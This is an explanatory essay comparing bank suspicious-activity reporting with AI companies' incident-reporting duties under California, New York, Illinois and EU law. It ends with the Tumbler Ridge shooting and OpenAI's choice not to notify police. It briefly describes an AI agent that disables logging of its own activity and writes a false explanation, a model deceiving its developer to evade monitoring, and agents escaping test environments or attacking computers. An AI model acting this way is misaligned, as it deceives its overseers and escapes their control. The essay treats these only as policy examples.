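# What suspicious activity reporting by banks teaches about incident reporting inside AI companies

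## What is a suspicious activity report, and who decides to file it?

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is what a bank or other covered business sends to the state about activity that may be linked to crime. Casinos, insurers, securities brokers and money transfer firms also file SARs. Some countries call them suspicious transaction reports or suspicious matter reports. They go to a financial intelligence unit, a national body that analyses them and passes information to investigators. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In Britain the unit is part of the National Crime Agency (NCA).

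When a bank cashier notices something odd, or monitoring software flags it, the first report usually goes to a designated officer inside the bank. That officer investigates and decides whether to file an external report with the government, which is the suspicious activity report (SAR). British law calls this person the nominated officer, many British firms say money laundering reporting officer, and American banks have a Bank Secrecy Act officer. AI companies also have employees and automated monitors that detect worrying things, some of which a government might need to know about, so the bank arrangement is a natural one to consider copying. How well it would transfer depends a good deal on the details of the bank rules.

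The American system grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report large cash dealings. In 1992 Congress gave the Treasury the power to demand reports of suspicious transactions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act tightened the rules and barred government officials from telling people that a bank had reported them, according to a federal rulemaking text on vLex. Filing grew, and by 2004 it worried FinCEN's director, William J. Fox. In *Remarks of William J. Fox* (2004), he told bankers and lawyers that institutions were filing in ever increasing numbers, often when the facts did not meet the legal standard. More recently American regulators have moved towards lighter demands. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals from April and July 2026 to concentrate on "significant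 or systemic" failures in a bank's programme and leave minor technical ones alone.

Under the Drug Trafficking Act 1994, people in Britain had to report suspected money laundering only if it involved drug money. Parliament replaced that duty with a wider one in the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, which covers the proceeds of any crime and has applied to banks since February 2003.

### From a cashier's worry to the state

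A hypothetical florist in Ohio normally deposits about $6,000 in cash a month at a mid-sized bank. Over three weeks in May, the owner makes nine cash deposits of between $9,000 and $9,800 at four branches, and after each one wires most of the money to a company abroad. A cashier remembers the owner asking how large a cash deposit has to be before the bank must fill in a form. Banks must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up deposits to avoid that report, known as structuring, is itself illegal. The cashier tells the compliance department, and in the same week the bank's software raises an alert on the account.

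Some bank software of this kind applies fixed rules, and some compares a customer with the customer's own past or with similar customers, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, a joint council of the federal bank regulators. A badly chosen rule can miss obvious cases, such as the florist, if the filter reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day. Newer systems look for statistical patterns across many accounts. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) argues that this changes the job of bank staff to reviewing what the model has flagged, under pressure from the number of alerts and sometimes without being able to see why the model flagged it.

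At this point nobody has told the government anything. An investigator in the compliance department pulls the account history, checks what the owner said about the business when opening the account, and searches public sources. Often there is an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house, which can make an account look strange for a month. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, states that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must also have some information that the customer is trying to evade the cash report. In the florist's case, that information comes from the cashier's recollection, which the software could not have supplied.

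The investigator does not have to establish what crime, if any, is involved, which the FFIEC says is law enforcement's job. The investigator writes up the findings with a recommendation, and the file goes to whoever decides whether to submit a report. In an American bank, the decision may rest with one person or a committee, and a committee needs a set procedure for resolving disagreements. According to *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024), a Law360 article by two lawyers, software can help sort the evidence and draft the text, but compliance staff and their managers still make the decision, as regulators expect.

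The FFIEC manual advises banks to record the specific reason for filing or not filing a SAR. FinCEN and the regulators clarified in 2025 guidance that no rule requires a bank to record a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if it chooses to. This saves a lot of paperwork, but an outsider who later finds neither a SAR nor a note cannot tell whether someone reviewed the activity and was satisfied or nobody looked at it.

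The federal rule, printed in the eCFR as *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, gives a bank 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may be grounds for a report. If the bank has no suspect, it can take another 30 days to look for one. When something needs immediate attention, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

The FFIEC interprets the 30-day filing period as beginning only once the bank has carried out an appropriate review and concluded that the activity is suspicious. An alert alone does not count as detection, so the deadline is less strict than it sounds. The bank must finish its review within a "reasonable period of time", which varies with the case. If the software flags the florist on May 20 and the bank reaches its conclusion on July 1, the SAR is due on July 31, ten weeks after the alert.

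The SAR is an electronic form with boxes for the type of activity and a written narrative. The narrative matters most because it is the only place where the bank explains what happened and why it looked wrong. The bank keeps a copy of the form and the supporting documents for five years, and must give those documents to FinCEN or the police on request, without a court order. It also tells its board of directors, or a board committee, that it has filed. The bank decides whether to close the florist's account, though investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open.

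Two legal rules apply once the bank reports. Safe harbour is legal protection from being sued or punished for making a report. Under the American statute, in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, neither the bank nor its staff are liable to the florist for the disclosure, but the government can still bring civil or criminal actions against them. Tipping off is the offence of revealing that someone has made a report or may make one. The bank can still ask the florist where the cash came from, as American regulators restated in September 2026, so long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists.

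FinCEN then has to pass the report to any appropriate law enforcement agency or supervisor, or to an intelligence agency if the concern is international terrorism. Congress wanted reports to go to a single place as far as practicable, which lets one body combine what separate banks have seen. A single SAR about a florist may not lead anywhere, but it becomes more interesting if three other banks have reported payments to the same company abroad. FinCEN also studies reports in bulk. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, it published an analysis of online investment scams that drew on 33,904 reports from financial institutions and found about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

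### British and American rules compared

Both countries would expect a report on the florist, but they place the duty on different people.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Each person who learns something through work in a regulated business, and the nominated officer separately | The bank |
| State of mind | Knows, suspects, or has reasonable grounds to | Knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect |
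| Minimum sum | None | $5,000 for most reports |
| Deadline | As soon as is practicable | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |
| Who decides | The nominated officer | A person or committee the bank appoints |
| Where the report goes | NCA | FinCEN |

In Britain the duty to report falls on individuals at every step. Section 330 of the 2002 Act applies to an employee of a bank or other regulated business who knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money. The employee must also be able to identify the person or the whereabouts of the money, or have information that may help to do so. An employee who then tells neither the nominated officer nor the NCA commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Defences include having a reasonable excuse and, for lawyers, having received the information in privileged circumstances.

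The nominated officer's own duty begins when an internal report arrives. Under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, an officer who knows or suspects laundering as a result of that report, or has reasonable grounds to, must tell the NCA as soon as is practicable. The same test applies to the cashier. Firms outside the regulated sector can appoint nominated officers too, but under section 332 those officers commit an offence only if they actually know of or suspect laundering and fail to report it. Reasonable grounds for suspicion are not enough to convict them. The Gambling Commission's *Duties and responsibilities under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, for example, cites section 332 in its advice to gambling operators.

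In the United States, the duty to file falls on the bank. The statute also allows the Treasury to demand reports from a bank's directors, officers and employees, but the Treasury's rule for banks begins with "Every bank shall file". It applies to transactions of at least $5,000, including attempted ones. Bank regulators have their own rules, under which a bank must report suspected crimes by its own insiders whatever the amount, because a dishonest employee is a danger to the bank even when the sums are small.

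An international standard underlies the national rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, publishes Recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing. Under Recommendation 20, countries should require financial institutions to report promptly to the financial intelligence unit when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or are related to terrorist financing. Under Recommendation 21, countries should protect institutions and staff who report in good faith, and forbid them from disclosing that they have reported. Pavlidis and colleagues describe the Recommendations, which are not a treaty, as soft law that works mainly through the FATF's evaluations of each country. They also note that the exact reporting threshold still differs between legal systems.

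### How much suspicion is enough?

The leading English case on the meaning of "suspect" concerns Hilda Da Silva, whose husband, Mario, managed several coffee bars at King's Cross station in London. Over two years, wages for three "ghost workers", who did no work there, went into her bank accounts. A jury acquitted her of joining in the deception but convicted her of helping Mario keep the money while knowing or suspecting that he was engaged in crime. The trial judge had told the jurors that any "inkling or fleeting thought" that the money was criminal would be enough.

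The Court of Appeal judges in *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006) thought that this wording could mislead a jury. They held that to suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, point to specific facts, or rest on reasonable grounds. The judges regarded the trial judge's mistake as technical and let the conviction stand.

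They also considered someone who has a suspicion, thinks it over and honestly dismisses it because the evidence points the other way, which is close to a designated officer's daily work. In such a case, they said, a jury might need to be told that the suspicion has to be of a settled kind.

Da Silva was charged under an older statute with helping a launderer, not with failing to report one, but the case is still a good guide to the reporting duty. The judges noted that sections 330 and 331 of the 2002 Act use the same word, and in *Jacob Gross v R* (2024), a case about payments for illegally sold medicines, the Court of Appeal applied the same definition to laundering offences under that Act.

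This is a very low threshold. An officer who thinks the florist is probably honest may still have to report, because "probably honest" leaves a more than fanciful possibility of dishonesty. In the Da Silva judgment, the court quoted an earlier judge, Lord Devlin, who said that suspicion comes at or near the start of an investigation and prima facie proof, meaning enough evidence to support a case, comes at the end. A bank reports at the start and leaves the rest of the investigation to others.

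For regulated firms the threshold is lower still, because a person who suspected nothing can break the law if they had "reasonable grounds" for suspicion. The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* call this a negligence test. If a cashier should have suspected the florist, it is no defence that they didn't. The American rule is similarly broad. Among other things, it covers a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unlike the customer's usual business, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. The bank need not have any particular crime in mind.

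A SAR doesn't require that anyone has been harmed, and the activity it describes may turn out to be legal, whereas an accident report describes something that has gone wrong. British prosecutors hesitated for years over whether to charge people for not reporting in such cases. When Parliament debated the 2002 Act, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, said that the offence of failing to report would be used only where somebody had planned or carried out laundering. The first prosecution guidance followed that line, according to The Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences*. In June 2021 the Crown Prosecution Service changed its guidance, quoted in Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase in* (2021), to let prosecutors charge a person with not reporting even without enough evidence that any laundering was planned or took place. Such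 prosecutions had been rare until then.

A low threshold makes the decision not to report hard to defend afterwards. This is one cause of defensive reporting, which means filing a report mainly to avoid blame for not filing, without real suspicion. Fox thought that banks were doing this for understandable reasons, and that it made reports as a whole less valuable.

### Why one officer stands between staff and the state

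Under British law, a bank employee can satisfy section 330 by reporting a suspicion either to the nominated officer or directly to the National Crime Agency (NCA). The official notes suggest that the direct route might suit people who work alone. In a larger business, the nominated officer is expected to act as a "filter".

This arrangement makes it easy for employees to speak up. The cashier who mentions the florist's question has met their legal duty, whatever the officer decides next. They don't have to judge whether the matter should go to the state, or know how to write a SAR. Staff can only report what they have learned to recognise, so an employee who had no suspicion, and whose employer never gave the required training, has a defence for not reporting, and the fault lies with the employer.

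The other advantage is that the officer sees more than any one cashier. Each of the four branches took two or three unremarkable deposits from the florist. Somebody who receives reports from all four, along with the software's alerts and the record of the transfers abroad, can see all nine deposits and notice a pattern. This works only if the information reaches one place. Many banks have one department for fraud and another for money laundering, and the FFIEC warns that the two have to keep talking to each other.

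The officer who decides whether to file needs real authority. Under the manual, the decision-maker, whether a person or a committee, should have the final say, and examiners should look mainly at whether the process is sound. They should not criticize a bank that followed its own procedures and decided not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or there are signs of bad faith. Regulators should also be able to reach the officer. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that a bank's compliance officer for these rules must be in the United States and accessible to FinCEN and the bank's regulators, according to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.

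The weak point is how much depends on the officer's judgement. The cashier's legal duty ends once they have told the officer, even if the officer wrongly dismisses the report. The officer also works for the bank. This hardly matters when the suspect is a customer like the florist, whom the bank has little reason to protect, but it matters much more when the suspect is somebody senior inside the bank. American practice partly addresses this problem. If the subject of a SAR is the bank's president or a director, the bank should depart from its usual policy of notifying the board, keep the news from that person, and inform senior people who are not involved.

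## What must AI companies report today, and who inside them decides?

A bank cashier needs only a suspicion to start the reporting process, and someone at the bank is responsible for handling it. AI companies work under newer and narrower rules. As of December 2026, the main American one is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first law of its kind in the country, with a start date of January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start a year later. The European Union already requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but has postponed a separate reporting duty for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring.

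All these duties fall on companies, and none of the laws names an officer who must receive staff concerns and decide whether to tell the state.

### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. When Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law would cover.

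A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives four kinds:

- Somebody gets at a model's weights without permission, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.
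- Harm results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

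A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime like theft or murder without meaningful human oversight. The act leaves unclear how much harm makes such a risk "materialize". Any harm might be enough, or the harm might have to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion.

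Suppose an engineer at a large AI company finds that an outsider has copied the weights of its best model. A bank would have to report an account on much weaker evidence. But SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft unless someone is hurt as a result, which may not happen until months later.

The provision on deceptive models is a partial exception, since it can apply before any harm. Suppose an AI agent doing programming work inside the company switches off the logging of some of its activity and then writes a false explanation. If this happened in a test meant to provoke such behaviour, the company need not report it. Otherwise somebody has to judge whether the agent was deceptive or made a mistake, and then whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale the act describes. Bank officers also have to judge ambiguous signs, but their threshold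 for reporting is far lower, and in Britain they need only a possibility that is more than fanciful.

California's legislators narrowed the definition deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns since the committee had last passed the bill. One change limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because a company can usually tell whether someone has died, and it spares the agency from reading thousands of reports about odd-looking logs. But the state may first hear about a stolen model from people the model has injured.

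### Deadlines, contents and penalties in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to warn. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that, except in cases involving deception, the rule will probably apply only where some harm has happened and more is about to follow.

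The act does not define "discovering". The FFIEC interprets the filing period for American banks as starting after an appropriate review, and an AI company might argue for the same reading. On a stricter reading, the 15 days would start when an engineer first saw the logs, even if the legal department did not know about them.

The report can be very short. Cal OES's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The last item matters because companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. A developer that learns more can file an amended report. Unlike an American bank that files a SAR, the developer has no duty under the act to keep the documents behind the report and hand them over on request.

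A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The legislature cut the cap from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For any company that qualifies as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

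Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The agency must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general can send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

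Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can learn of a danger from these summaries before it causes harm, but they arrive only on that schedule and cover only what the company chose to assess. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not require a company to tell Cal OES if it learns of a specific and substantial danger to the public between summaries. The act protects certain employees who report such a danger, which leaves the decision to them.

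### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's legislature first passed a broader version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version would have required companies to report incidents such as the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. It would have covered the engineer's discovery of the stolen weights. The legislature then repealed that version and replaced it with one that copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

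New York differs from California mainly in its deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or of learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Because of the "or", a company that had the facts on Monday but reached its formal conclusion three weeks later might claim that the 72 hours began on the later date. The legislature presumably added the reasonable-belief test to prevent this, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats it as the governing standard. Penalties for large developers go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

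New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks and their anti-money-laundering controls. AI companies will therefore report to a department with long experience of banks' compliance officers, but the act has no nominated officer and no form resembling a SAR. It does require each large developer to give the office a main contact and two substitutes. Their job is to receive government inquiries, so information from staff need not pass through them.

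Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers the same four kinds of incident and sets the same 72-hour deadline, but uses only the reasonable-belief test, so a slow internal review cannot postpone the deadline. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same maximum penalties as New York's. The reporting section sets no later start date, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups incident reports with the duties that begin in 2028.

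From January, a single incident could therefore require reports to four state offices, on two different deadlines. American banks avoid this by sending SARs to one place, FinCEN. The state laws could allow something similar, because each lets a developer satisfy the state's reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has officially recognised it. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster, will recognise only a federal system that also includes independent audits.

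The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require certain large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, among other duties. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, expected lawmakers to keep debating the bill's reporting thresholds and deadlines, and whether it should override state law.

### The European Union's two duties

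European law separates AI systems used for particular risky purposes from the general-purpose models that many of them run on.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers what the act calls high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. The company that provides such a system must report a "serious incident". The act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

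- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

As adopted in 2024, the act gives a provider up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood that the provider's system was responsible is enough to require a report. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a connection. This is the closest any of the AI laws comes to the wording of the bank rules, but the suspicion concerns only the cause of a death that has already happened.

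The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents was to begin in August 2026. In September 2025 the European Commission invited comments on how it should work, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to lighten the act. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Pinsent Masons, writing before final adoption, listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties due for delay.

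The omnibus also redirects many of the reports from national market surveillance authorities to the Commission's AI Office. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the Office will have sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in that group must report serious incidents directly to the Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. For example, if OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, while a small software firm that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. Some of the small firm's paperwork would be simpler, but it would not be exempt from Article 73, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

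Article 55, which is already in force, requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these reports, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

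The Code gives a company two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the copying out of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. The company then sends updates while the incident continues, and a final report after resolving it. Under the Code, the company whose weights were stolen would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even though nobody has been hurt. California requires no report at that stage. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying duty.

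### Who inside the company hears about it?

In a British bank, the nominated officer connects the cashier's report and the bank's report as two steps in one process. SB 53 has a version of each step but does not connect them.

Every large frontier developer in California must have an internal process that lets "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, raise concerns anonymously. They can do so if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They don't have to wait for anyone to be hurt, so their threshold for reporting is much closer to the cashier's than the company's is.

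The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused of wrongdoing. British law gives the cashier no similar right to hear what the nominated officer did with a report. Regular updates may encourage staff to speak up, and they let an employee who thinks the company is ignoring the problem go to the attorney general instead.

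It is less clear who may use the process. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that "covered employee" could mean anyone who works on information security, or only the few people in the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. It also thinks that all employees can most likely use the channel to report breaches of the law. Contractors may not be able to, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour and they may be best placed to notice a problem. By contrast, British law puts the duty to report on everyone who learns something through work in a regulated business.

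The larger gap is that SB 53 does not say who should read an employee's message once it has been sent through the channel. Whoever reads it has no duty to consider whether Cal OES needs to know, to record a reason for not reporting it, or even to tell the person who files the company's reports. In Britain, an internal report gives the nominated officer a personal legal duty, and neglecting it can lead to prison. A large developer in California has to publish a framework describing its internal governance and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It could name one responsible person in that framework, but it doesn't have to.

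SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers designate senior personnel to carry out their safety protocols, and New York's original RAISE text had a similar clause. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has one. Illinois has a weaker requirement. From 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit, and the auditor must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing its safety framework. A company that has appointed nobody will presumably get a bad audit. Illinois does not require that these people receive reports from staff or have the final say over what the company reports to the state.

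Some companies have created their own posts or committees. Anthropic's is the most like a bank's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer. In the October 2024 version, staff could notify this officer anonymously of possible breaches of the policy, and the officer had to deal with the reports and take serious cases to the board. Unlike a bank's compliance officer, who does not normally approve customers' business plans, this officer also helped decide whether to release models. An employee who thought a release had broken the policy might therefore be complaining to one of the people who had approved it.

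OpenAI divided the work differently in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A separate policy lets employees raise concerns about how the company applies the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also relied on internal councils. It also provided for voluntary external reports before any harm occurred. The company would aim to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

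These arrangements mostly concern whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas a bank compliance department handles a steady flow of individual cases and decides whether to file a report on each. The European Code of Practice comes a little closer to giving one person independent responsibility. Signatories must assign a senior executive to monitor their risk management, and that executive cannot also be in charge of research or product development. This would avoid the conflict of interest in Anthropic's 2024 arrangement, but the Code does not assign decisions about incident reports to this executive.

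### Bank and AI duties compared

Bank and AI rules differ in what must have happened and how sure the reporter must be. A bank reports based on a suspicion. California requires a report only after the company discovers an incident, which in most cases must have involved injury. New York and Illinois require one once the company reasonably believes that one of California's four kinds of incident has already occurred. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours gets news of a disaster to the government sooner, but in the example of the engineer with the stolen weights, the company still has nothing it must report to any of the three states.

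| | Banks | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicion, or reasonable grounds for it | Harm, or deception by a model that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Serious harm, or a serious security breach such as theft of weights |
| Who must report | Britain: staff and the nominated officer. US: the bank | The developer | The developer | The company that provides the model |
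| Who decides | Britain: the nominated officer. US: a person or committee the bank appoints | Anyone the company chooses | Anyone the company chooses | Anyone the company chooses |
| Deadline | Britain: as soon as is practicable. US: 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the incident |
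| Penalty for not reporting | Britain: up to five years in prison. US: civil penalties, and prosecution for wilful failures | Up to $1 million, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a report to its subject is illegal | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information |

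## Are AI companies reporting on their users or on themselves?

When a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) about a customer, it may lose that customer, but it is reporting someone else's conduct and isn't admitting that it did anything wrong. AI companies have two kinds of incidents to report. A user report is about what one of the company's users did or planned, such as a conversation about shooting people. A self-report is about a failure of the company's own model, staff or safeguards, such as an AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into somebody's computers. User reports are much like SARs, but a self-report gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence against the company that wrote it.

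Even when a bank reports one of its own staff, it is often the victim, as when a cashier steals from it.

| | Bank's SAR | User report | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A customer | A user | The company's own model, staff or safeguards |
| American duty to file | On suspicion | For child sexual abuse material, but no clear duty for threats of violence | For critical safety incidents, under state law |
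| Who may notice first | The bank's staff or software | The company's staff or software | The company, or an outsider it has harmed |
| Main risks of filing | Losing a customer | Accusing a harmless user, and having to explain the chatbot's replies | Penalties, subpoenas and lawsuits |

Two cases that came to light in 2026 involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In one, the company decided not to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people. In the other, its own AI agents attacked another company.

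### The account that OpenAI banned

On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier shot himself in a truck full of explosives outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and the blast injured seven bystanders. An OpenAI investigator then found that the soldier had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times story from February 2026, OpenAI responded by creating an internal channel called AutoInvestigator. Software assesses what users write and alerts investigators when someone seems to be moving towards something more frightening. At the time, ChatGPT had about 800 million users a week.

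This is close to how a bank works, where software raises alerts and people investigate them. In June 2025 the system flagged a Canadian user whose conversations discussed gun violence. OpenAI considered telling the police, decided there was no imminent, credible plan to hurt anyone, and banned the account for breaking its rules. The user got around the ban by opening a second account, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

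On February 10, 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the secondary school. OpenAI then gave the authorities information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 21. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in the federal court in San Francisco, after 37 by families and victims. The province wants OpenAI to cover costs including policing, health care and a new school. The most important allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused.

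No court has tested that allegation, and by late September OpenAI had not answered it. The company called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it was committed to working with governments and law enforcement. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

The province's first claim relies on a 1976 ruling about a psychotherapist. A patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained the patient briefly and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Courts have never applied this duty to an AI company. In *Should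 AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, the law professor Anat Lior points out that people who write violent things to a chatbot often name no target, and that the moderators who read them are not clinicians. The public does not know whether the Tumbler Ridge shooter named anybody, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations.

### What an officer could have changed at Tumbler Ridge

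A designated officer would have added little to the first two steps, because the software detected the account and employees reviewed it eight months before the killings. Other cases may go wrong much earlier in the process. In a lawsuit that Lior describes, a father says that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it, and the son took his own life. An officer who had to deal with every flag, or at least every cluster of flags, might have made a difference in that case.

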